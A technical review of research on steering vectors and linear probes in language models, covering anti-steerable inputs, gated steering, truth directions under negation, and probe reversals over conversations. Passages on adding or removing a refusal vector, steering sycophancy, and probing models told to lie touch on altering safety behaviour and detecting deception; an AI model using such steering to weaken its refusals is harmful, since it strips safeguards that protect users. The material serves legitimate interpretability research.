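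They also steered the model along the ring and asked it to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour hardly changed, but it shifted by one to two hours when they moved the hidden state off the ring, along the rest of the difference between late and early prompts. The weekdays therefore look like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, which fits Olah's picture of rays fairly well. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved hidden states mostly inward or outward along a day's ray, and only a little from one day towards the other.

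This probably shouldn't worry someone with a refusal vector much, because a constant vector requires only its own concept to be a direction. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. But success with refusal is weak evidence that another concept is also a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that anyone claiming linearity should name the model, the layer, the exact concept and the data. In one of their examples, a model trained on the board game Othello, the result depended on how the concept was defined. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

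### The same concept in two contexts

A concept can be linear in every context and still have different directions in different contexts. Suppose that adding the concept shifts h by (2, 0) in context A and by (0, 2) in context B. With equal numbers of examples from each, the difference of means is (1, 1). In context A, adding this vector produces half of the concept's shift and an equally large shift in a direction unrelated to the concept there. The same happens in context B with the coordinates swapped. Doubling the vector to (2, 2) produces the full shift in both contexts but also doubles the unrelated part.

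The concept does, however, raise the score of a probe along (1, 1) by 2 in both contexts, since (2, 0)·(1, 1) = (0, 2)·(1, 1) = 2. If hidden states without the concept have similar scores in A and B, one cut-off separates them from states with the concept. High probe accuracy across many contexts therefore doesn't establish premise 2.

Now suppose the shifts are (2, 0) in A and (−2, 0) in B. The mean vector is zero, so steering with it does nothing. If both contexts start from the same hidden state, a single linear probe also fails, because the states with the concept lie on both sides of the states without it. Yet the concept is still a direction within each context, and a probe trained on that context alone would work.

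Both cases follow one pattern. Any two shifts consist of a shared part plus or minus a part that changes sign between the contexts:

- (2, 0) and (0, 2) are (1, 1) plus and minus (1, −1).
- (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are (0, 0) plus and minus (2, 0).

Averaging activation differences into a single vector keeps the part they share and cancels the rest. Consistent with this, Braun found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in similar directions.

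Whether the missing part matters depends on how the later layers use the two coordinates. If they add them, as the probe does, then (1, 1) changes the sum by the same amount as (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the vector works even though it matches neither context. If they use only the first coordinate in context A, the vector has half the effect of (2, 0) there.

Truth may be a real example of a concept with a shared part and a varying part. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) cites a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth in a way that holds for both affirmative and negated statements, but in a subspace with several dimensions.

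Directions for weekdays seem to vary less with context. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of short web excerpts ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding text shifted all seven hidden states together, without rotating them around the ring. Subtracting one state from another cancels this common shift, so the differences between days stayed much the same across contexts. But the model can largely look up a weekday from a single word, whereas it has to infer harmfulness or truth from the surrounding text, so the directions for those concepts may well be less consistent.

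### Equal pushes with unequal effects

Adding a small vector v to a hidden state h changes the hidden state at a later layer by approximately J(h)v. The Jacobian J(h) is a matrix whose entries give the change in each number of the later state per unit change in each number of h. Premise 3 requires J(h)v to have the same effect for every h, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect can vary with h.

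Gupta and colleagues measured the overall size of this matrix between layers 2 and 28, at points on and around the weekday ring. It was smallest at the seven weekdays and larger in between, so when they moved the hidden state around the ring in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Excluding the seven words for the days weakened the pattern but didn't remove it, so the fact that the output vocabulary has a separate word for each day may explain only part of it.

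Adding the same vector can do almost nothing from one starting hidden state and switch the model's behaviour from another. This is a bigger problem for steering concepts that come in degrees than for steering towards a stable state, where the vector only has to bring the hidden state close to the target and small errors in strength won't matter.

Context can have a similar effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along one direction has very different effects at different points in a conversation. It also reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can end up represented as non-factual, mostly when the conversation is about that information. The second result doesn't by itself show that the direction changed, because the information may have moved from one side of an unchanged direction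 to the other. This could happen if, for instance, the direction tracks what is true within the conversation. Either explanation would be a problem for a researcher who added the vector to make answers more factual.

### When movement along a path becomes a constant vector

Premises 1, 2 and 4 meet in a question about geometry. Suppose that a concept comes in degrees, and that p(z) is the hidden state when its degree is z. As z increases, p(z) traces a path through activation space. To raise the degree by α, an intervention has to add

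p(z + α) − p(z),

which generally depends on the starting point z. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this rule to steer text-to-image models, and they show when it reduces to ordinary steering. If p(z) = a + zw, with a and w constant, then

p(z + α) − p(z) = a + (z + α)w − a − zw = αw.

The starting point has dropped out, leaving a constant vector.

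The converse also holds for smooth paths. If, for every α, the displacement is the same at every z, then differentiating with respect to z gives p′(z + α) − p′(z) = 0. The velocity is therefore constant, so the path is a straight line. If the displacement is the same at every z for only one value of α, the path can still curve. On a helix, for example, a step of one full turn is the same vector from every starting point.

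The two halves of the condition can fail separately. If p(z) = z²w, the path is straight for positive z but uneven. Going from 1 to 2 takes 3w and going from 2 to 3 takes 5w, so the direction can stay fixed but the strength has to vary with z. If the path bends, as on the weekday circle, the direction has to change. In Butt and colleagues' terms, a concept can be linearly identifiable without being linearly traversable.

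One study measured how far real paths bend in the image generator FLUX.1, using concepts with five ordered levels, such as hair from straight to coily. For the levels in between, the part of the displacement perpendicular to the line between the endpoints was typically over 70% as long as the whole displacement. Language models may differ, and these measurements come from the update that a single block adds to the hidden state. The fitted curves were closer to straight over short stretches, so a constant vector may still be a fair approximation for small changes.

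### One strength for every input

Even at the last layer, where a vector shifts the log-odds equally in every context, one strength has unequal effects on behaviour. Suppose that a refusal vector adds 4 to the log-odds of refusing, and consider three requests:

| Request | Log-odds before | Chance of refusal before | Log-odds after | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | −2 | 12% | +2 | 88% |
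| Harmful but disguised | −6 | 0.2% | −2 | 12% |
| Harmless | −8 | 0.03% | −4 | 1.8% |

The vector works well on the plainly harmful request and has little effect on the harmless one. This is the best case for premise 5. A constant vector can have selective results if the model already responds very differently to the two kinds of request. But the disguised request still gets through, and no single strength handles all three requests well. Raising the strength to 8 would bring the disguised request's chance of refusal to 88%, but it would also bring the harmless request's to 50%.

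Strengths are also hard to compare between studies because the same coefficient can produce quite different displacements. Yao and colleagues note that one common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, rescales its vectors to equal length across behaviours but not across layers, although hidden states grow longer in later layers. Another method, Activation Addition, doesn't rescale its vectors at all.

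A better refusal vector would still harm the model's responses to harmless requests. In Park and colleagues' intervention sense, a perfect vector changes its own concept and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect refusal vector would still make the model more likely to refuse a question about yoga, because refusal is the concept it changes. The definition doesn't cover inputs where the intended change is itself unwanted.

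### What a gate changes

Gating deals with these unwanted changes most directly, because the vector is absent when the gate is off. It can also help with concepts whose direction varies, but only if the gate separates the relevant contexts. In the two-context example, a gate that opens only in context A lets the researcher use (2, 0), the right vector for A. A gate that opens in both contexts still adds the same vector in both, so (1, 1) works no better than it did without the gate. When the shifts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), a continuously scaled vector could produce both if its scale became negative in context B.

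The table assumes a gate that recognises its input type correctly, which is a further premise that a constant vector doesn't need.

| Premise | About | With a gated constant vector |
|---|---|---|
| The concept corresponds to a direction | Representation | Kept: the intervention still adds a single direction |
| The direction is the same in every context | Representation | Partly relaxed: it has to be the same only across inputs that open the gate |
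| Later layers respond in the same way in every context | Use | Partly relaxed: the response has to be similar only across inputs that open the gate |
| One strength suits all inputs | Use, and where hidden states start | Partly relaxed: an on/off gate needs one strength for the whole input type, while a continuous gate can vary it |
| The vector does little harm on inputs that don't need it | Use, and what the user wants | Relaxed for inputs outside the type, but kept for inputs within it that already show the behaviour |

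## Steering experiments on whether one vector works for every input

A vector can shift a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average but in the opposite direction on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure this input by input. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards or a willingness to accept new goals. They tested each vector on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with questions they had not used to build it.

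Each question offers two answers, A and B, one of which matches the trait. Tan and colleagues recorded the log-odds of the matching answer against the other at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the **steerability**. If the log-odds are −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2. An input with a negative slope is **anti-steerable**, because adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely.

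Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the trait would produce roughly the same result, since its effects should go each way about equally often. An input also counts as anti-steerable whether its log-odds fall by 0.01 or its answer flips. But in sets with low steerability, such as the one about immediate rewards, the inputs often formed two separate clusters, which small random effects wouldn't produce.

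Bias towards one answer letter explains some of the pattern. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the matching answer and, as a side effect, 2 to the log-odds of B against A. The log-odds of the matching answer then rise by 3 when that answer is B and fall by 1 when it is A. If the questions are evenly split, the average effect is +1, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues found such biases towards A or B, and towards "Yes" or "No" in datasets that used those answers, with the favoured answer varying between datasets. They had balanced the letters when building the vectors, but this did not prevent the biases. In some datasets the biases accounted for a large share of the variation in effect between inputs, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

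The vectors often still worked when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues added a line that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as telling the model that humans were watching it, and then applied vectors built without that line. Sets whose vectors steered well under the original prompt usually had vectors that steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was somewhat weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. The ranking of the sets was also similar across the two models (0.769), so a vector's success seems to depend largely on the trait and the questions.

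These correlations support a shared direction, but they compare averages for whole sets, so they don't show that a vector works on every input in a set. Tan and colleagues point out that success on the kind of prompt used to build a vector shows only local linearity, because smooth functions look linear over a short enough distance. Transfer to other prompts is a harder test, although adding a line before the same kind of question is a fairly mild change. Transfer was also slightly better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback when the goal is to steer it towards something it doesn't normally do.

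### Seven ways to build the same vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 of these question sets, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. Braun's thesis, posted in February 2026, reports the same experiments at greater length.

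Their seven types of prompt each used at least one of three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. A prompt with none of these would provide no contrast between the two sides. Tan and colleagues had used only the filled-in letter.

All seven prompt types shifted the log-odds in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of test inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. On the six most steerable sets, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 depending on the prompt type, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs in these sets still moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable sets, around half of inputs did, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

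Vectors for the same trait could point in very different directions. The cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Part of the reason is probably just that the hidden states come from different points in the response. When the letter is filled in, the model is about to write whatever follows it, whereas without the letter the model is still about to choose one.

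Despite these differences, the prompt types largely agreed about which sets were easy to steer, with many correlations above 0.8. They agreed much less about individual inputs. The vector from the five-example prompt even tended to work better on inputs where many of the others worked worse. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on both the input and the vector, and a vector may steer an input that another vector built for the same trait does not.

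### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two measurements of the training activations that predict how well a set will steer. **Directional agreement** is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences from individual pairs of examples. **Separability** measures how cleanly the two groups of hidden states divide along the steering vector. After projecting both groups onto it, the researchers compute

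d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' means and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. With bell-shaped distributions, a random state with the trait would then lie further along the vector than a random one without it only about 76% of the time.

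Sets that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. This makes sense if the trait has a consistent direction in some sets and not in others. When the differences point in similar directions, their average resembles each of them. A shift large enough to move one state from one group to the other may be too small, or unnecessary, for another state when the groups overlap.

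But directional agreement can be high for reasons unrelated to steering. Prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement. In most sets, when the letter was not filled in, ten pairs gave a vector whose cosine similarity to the full-data vector was above 0.95. The vectors from prompts with instructions steered no better than the rest. Since every pair contrasts much the same instructions, the differences probably share a direction that reflects the wording as much as the trait. The measure seems useful for comparing traits under one kind of prompt, but much less useful for choosing between prompts.

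Braun also looked for directions that separate the groups better than the difference of means does. Two standard classifiers found such directions even in sets that steer badly, where the groups overlapped along the steering vector. However, Braun trained the classifiers on 1,000 hidden states and measured the separation on the same ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels, so the separation is very weak evidence that the trait is present and the difference of means points the wrong way.

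### How much of each difference survives averaging

Braun's thesis gives a simple way to see the disagreement between differences. Write Δ for the difference from one pair and s for the average of all the differences, which is the steering vector. Now compare the average length of the differences with the length of their average:

M = mean(‖Δ‖) / ‖s‖.

M can never be below 1. To see why, let θ be the angle between a given Δ and s. The projection of Δ onto s is ‖Δ‖ cos θ, and the average of these projections is the length of s itself, because projecting and averaging can be done in either order. So

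‖s‖ = mean(‖Δ‖ cos θ) ≤ mean(‖Δ‖),

since a cosine is at most 1. Dividing by ‖s‖ gives M ≥ 1, provided s is not zero. (Braun gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of convex functions such as length.) M equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. For the shifts (2, 0) and (0, 2) from the two-context example, the average length is 2 and the average is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so M is also about 1.41.

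In Braun's data, M was near 2 for the most steerable sets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, M would be 1 divided by their average cosine with s. An M of 2 would then correspond to an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of around 60°, and an M of 4 would correspond to an angle of around 76°. So even in the best sets, the steering vector matches the individual differences rather poorly.

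The average difference s can still steer well even when M is high, because much of what averaging cancels may be irrelevant. If every difference were s plus a perpendicular part √3 times as long, pointing in a random direction each time, M would be 2. But s would still contain everything that matters as long as later layers ignored the perpendicular parts. The answer letters must raise M in the same way, because each difference includes a change from A to B or from B to A, which lengthens it and then largely cancels in the average. A high M therefore shows that the differences vary in direction, but not that they vary in the part related to the trait.

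### Too simple or too flexible

Braun treats a steering method as a choice of **function class**, the set of functions from which training picks one to apply to the hidden state. Ideally, that function would turn the hidden state of a model without the target trait into that of a model with it, and leave all other information unchanged. Using a constant vector s limits the class to functions that add a multiple of s to the hidden state. On Llama 2 7B, s has 4,096 adjustable numbers.

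If no function of this form comes close to the ideal one, the result is **approximation error**, which more training data won't remove. A richer class may contain a better function, but it also contains many bad ones that happen to fit the training examples. The error from picking one of those is called **estimation error**. A rule that multiplies h by an unrestricted matrix before adding a vector has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Braun's 250 pairs would supply only about 1 million target values, so infinitely many such rules would fit them exactly, and most would presumably do badly on new inputs. Methods that use a matrix therefore need a penalty or a restriction on its form.

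According to Braun, a constant vector is flexible enough if the differences have similar directions and similar lengths. Relative to their average, the lengths varied about as much in sets that steer well as in sets that steer badly, so direction seems to be the main problem. If so, an on/off gate can avoid pushing an anti-steerable input in the wrong direction, but it can't push it in the right one.

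Braun describes these results as correlations, since a coherent representation of a trait could produce both high agreement and good steering. The results also come from only one 2023 model and one question format.

### Constant vectors on newer models

A constant vector works quite well in some later tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, towards and away from seven behaviours, such as refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, limiting how far scores on three general benchmarks could fall, and fixed these choices before the final test.

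The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, almost the same as the 12.5 points on the questions used for selection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, as did vectors computed after randomly swapping which example in a pair had the behaviour. The gain therefore depends on the vector's direction and doesn't come from tuning to particular questions. Because the gain is an average, the probability could still have fallen on a sizeable minority of inputs.

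The gains shrank when the subject changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language-processing research, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically clear in 9. Among vectors with a clear gain on their original subject, the median vector kept a little under half of that gain on the new one. Steering also reduced accuracy outside the three protected benchmarks. When a loss of three points was allowed on those benchmarks, accuracy on a small sample of school mathematics problems fell by about ten points on average, though most of the individual drops were not statistically clear.

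*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) examines which concepts a difference of means can steer. It uses an easily computed score: how often the correct answer ranks first when the model's own output step is applied to its hidden states at a given layer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers and five models, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. For continents, the highest score was 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points on Llama 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the score was below 0.05 and steering typically added less than one point.

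Where the score is low but a nonlinear probe can recover the answer, Billa concludes that the model has the information in a form that a difference of means can't use. If so, some steering failures may come from choosing the wrong layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear probe could recover the answers to five kinds of factual and word-pattern question at the middle layer, but steering had an effect only at much later layers. The choice of layer doesn't explain the failures that Tan and colleagues found, because they searched the layers again for their worst sets and almost always selected the same layer as before.

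Billa's result may also be specific to steering towards a particular next word. The task vectors for naming capitals in *Steerable but Not Decodable* worked despite a very low score of this kind. Even with single-word answers, the prediction failed when Billa compared five groups of questions that differed in format and number of possible answers (correlation 0.18, indistinguishable from zero).

Success can also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models showed no improvement or got worse. These results are stronger evidence of the risk of testing on a handful of models than of how well differences of means work, since one of the methods changes how the model picks words and another came from work on learning from examples in the prompt.

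### Why some inputs move the wrong way

For a small push, calculus gives a compact description of an anti-steerable input. Let g(h) be the gradient, the direction in which the log-odds of the matching answer rise fastest from the hidden state h. Adding αv changes the log-odds by about

α g(h)·v.

An input is anti-steerable if g(h) and v are more than 90° apart. If g(h) were the same for all inputs, every input would have the same steerability, no matter how badly the researcher estimated v. The spread in steerability that Tan and colleagues found therefore means that later layers respond to the same vector differently across inputs, or that the log-odds measure different things across inputs. A better v could still help by making steerability positive for every input.

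Multiple-choice questions change what the log-odds measure because the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, which causes the letter biases. Tan and colleagues still used this format because free-form answers are hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two formats usually give similar results.

If the format were the whole problem, free-form answers should look more reliable, and so far they don't. Raj had a language model score free-form replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour, using 24 prompts for each:

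| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered towards it or away from it. The samples are small, and nobody checked the scores against human judgement. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also warns that strong steering often produces broken text that a judge can mistake for hallucination, which might explain the hallucination results in the last row.

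*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors did best on most behaviours in free-form answers, much as they did in multiple choice. But the methods compared were all ways of computing a constant vector, and they could all fail on the same inputs.

The vector itself could be flawed. Too little data is an unlikely cause in Braun's experiments, because for most sets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which raises the similarity a little. But a stable average can still include something unwanted if most of the examples contain it.

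Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that this happens and that a small part of the vector causes most of the damage. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they measured how sharply the probability of a target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. They then removed the part of the vector in the 15 most sharply curved directions. This part was only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed almost the same way as the original. In free-form text, the cleaned vector outperformed the original in all 25 comparisons. At one layer of Mistral, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

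The results for sycophancy are more mixed. A vector meant to make models correct misconceptions made their answers less honest, and cleaning the vector reduced this drop in honesty. Reversing the original vector did worse than cleaning it in 8 of 10 comparisons, so the vector's sign was not the only problem.

It isn't clear how much this explains about anti-steerable inputs in general. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from 20 pairs, and Braun found that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely. The cleaning may therefore partly remove noise that a larger sample would have averaged out. On Llama, the cleaning also cut the vector's overall effect on the model's word probabilities to between a quarter and a third of its original size. Some of the improvement might come from disturbing the model less, which lowering the steering strength could also do.

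The remaining explanation is that the trait itself depends on context, either because its direction changes or because later layers use the direction differently. This fits the low directional agreement in the worst sets and the finding that different vectors for one trait work on different inputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a version of this explanation that keeps concepts linear but drops the assumption that their directions are perpendicular. The geometry it derives varies by input, which would make steering unreliable even with a well-estimated vector. Steering experiments alone can't easily separate these possibilities because they measure only the effect of the product of g(h) and v, not the concept's direction in a given context.

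In practice, it may be enough to know in advance which inputs will respond to steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict this from the model's hidden states before the model has written a full reply. A gate based on such a prediction would select inputs by whether the vector works on them rather than by whether they are harmful, so a harmful request that the vector pushes the wrong way would get no steering.

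## Probing experiments on whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts

Steering leaves open whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts. Probes can help answer this because they read the hidden state directly. A probe that works in one context but fails in another suggests that either the concept's direction changed or the probe was detecting something other than the concept. Most of these experiments are about truth, because true and false statements are easy to write and label on any subject.

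### Truth probes and the word "not"

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that truth probes can transfer between very different subjects. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.49, about chance, compared with 0.97 for the probes.

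The training data contained both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. This matters because the probes transferred poorly from one kind of comparison to the other, with the 13B probe scoring 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. The 13B probe was wrong almost every time, probably because it had learned to detect whether the first number was bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

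Negation causes a similar failure. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain it with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Going from false to true therefore shifts h by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. The general truth direction t_G is the shared part of the two shifts, and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is the part that changes sign. Vicidomini computes both from differences of means, adding the affirmative and negated truth directions to get t_G and subtracting them to get t_P.

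Suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular and that a probe has learned the affirmative direction, t_G + t_P. Its ability to separate negated statements then depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it performs at chance. If t_P is longer, it calls true negated statements false.

Training on both kinds of statement lets a classifier use t_G alone. In Llama 3 8B, a classifier trained this way was 94% accurate on topics left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression did just as well when trained on the same mixed data, so most of the benefit comes from the data. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the classifier's accuracy fell to 75%, and logistic regression's fell to 70%. For lies told in role-play, Bürger and colleagues reported 95% accuracy in the first version of their paper but 82% in the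 conference abstract.

Bürger and colleagues used only layer 12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) covers every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well from the middle layers on. The formula predicts this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Their shares were roughly equal at layer 12, and t_G's was larger after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing. By the middle layers, a single direction works fairly well for both affirmative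 and negated statements.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of the results, their probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general question answering. Transfer is harder still for statements that involve counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

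### Probes that point different ways but agree

Poulis and colleagues also found that a short instruction can change a truth probe's direction. When the prompt first asked "Is the following correct?", the probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. Probes trained without the question performed much worse on prompts that included it, though only at some layers.

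A low cosine similarity on its own is weaker evidence. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes w₁ and w₂ with a measure that takes into account how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92. But if the hidden states have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second, the new measure is 0.995, because the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's score.

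This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe must also be good. But the ignored coordinate can matter a lot for steering. Adding (1, 5) moves a hidden state in nearly the opposite direction from adding (1, −5), even if the states normally vary little along the second coordinate.

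### Opposite day, chakras and consciousness

A conversation can change the context much more than a single "not" can. In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a truth probe's scores can reverse within a few exchanges.

The researchers first had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting "Yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, while others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. This let them measure how the model represented answers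 it would not have given.

Next they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the answer was factual, using generic questions with no earlier conversation. If φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other answer, their summary measure is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

added up over the questions. If the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the other −2, that question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, which means that the probe now favours the wrong answer.

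The first test used a short prompt in which the user announced that it was "opposite day", followed by two sample questions with wrong answers. The margin on new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new probe on the same questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, with labels always based on the facts. They then inserted two prewritten conversations into the model's context, one in which the model discussed whether it was conscious and another in which it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

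The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but became negative on questions about each conversation's topic. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung depending on which side the model was playing. The margin partly recovered when the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras.

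Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed only somewhat more after one about a language model gaining consciousness. The reversals also depended on model size. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, possibly because it uses context less in general.

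In a steering test described in an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues used the hidden state just before the answer to find the direction that best predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

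This is direct evidence against the premise that later layers respond to a direction the same way in every context. It doesn't show that the factuality direction from the main experiments affects behaviour. As the researchers point out, those experiments measured hidden states after the answer had appeared, while the steering test used a different position and a different direction. They also tested only a few conversations, did not identify the mechanism, and could not rule out that asking the question changed the representation.

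### Did the direction move, or did the probe measure something else?

The reversals could mean that truth has a direction and the conversation changed it. They could also mean that the probe was always measuring something else that usually goes with truth, such as the answer that the model's current role calls for.

The table compares the two probes' results with three quantities a probe might track. A plus means the factual answer gets the higher score, and "role's view" means what is true according to the character the model is playing.

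| Questions and context | Literal truth | Expected answer | Role's view | First probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no conversation | + | + | + | + | + |
| Science, opposite day | + | − | + | − | + (by design) |
| Science, after chakras conversation | + | + | + | + | + |
| Chakras, after chakras conversation | + | − | − | − | − |

The first probe matches the expected answer in every row, and the retrained probe matches the role's view, so the results can be explained without any direction having moved. Gemma's answers also fit this explanation. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. If the conversation had changed the direction of truth in general, the answers about general facts should have reversed too.

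It therefore seems more likely that the probe measured the wrong thing, but the direction of truth could also have changed for one topic only. That possibility is hard to test because, for chakra questions asked after the conversation, the facts and the role's view are opposites, so any probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign reversed.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives an example of how a direction can appear to reverse. Its prompts state two facts, such as what Ruby eats and what Simon eats, and then ask about one of the two people. The change in the hidden state between the two questions keeps nearly the same direction when the names change, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.93, but it reverses when the order of the facts is swapped. The direction distinguishes the first person mentioned from the second, though a researcher who had always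 mentioned Ruby first might have thought it distinguished Ruby from Simon.

Separating the two readings requires contexts in which the facts and the expected answer vary independently, such as one with a character who is right about some chakra questions and wrong about others. If one probe trained across many such contexts also worked in a new kind of context, there would be a stable direction that the earlier probes had missed. If every context needed its own probe, the direction would really depend on context.

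Existing experiments only partly test whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained separate probes under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, and all of them predicted the instructed answer well. But under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so this result can't show whether the probes detected the truth or the instructed answer.

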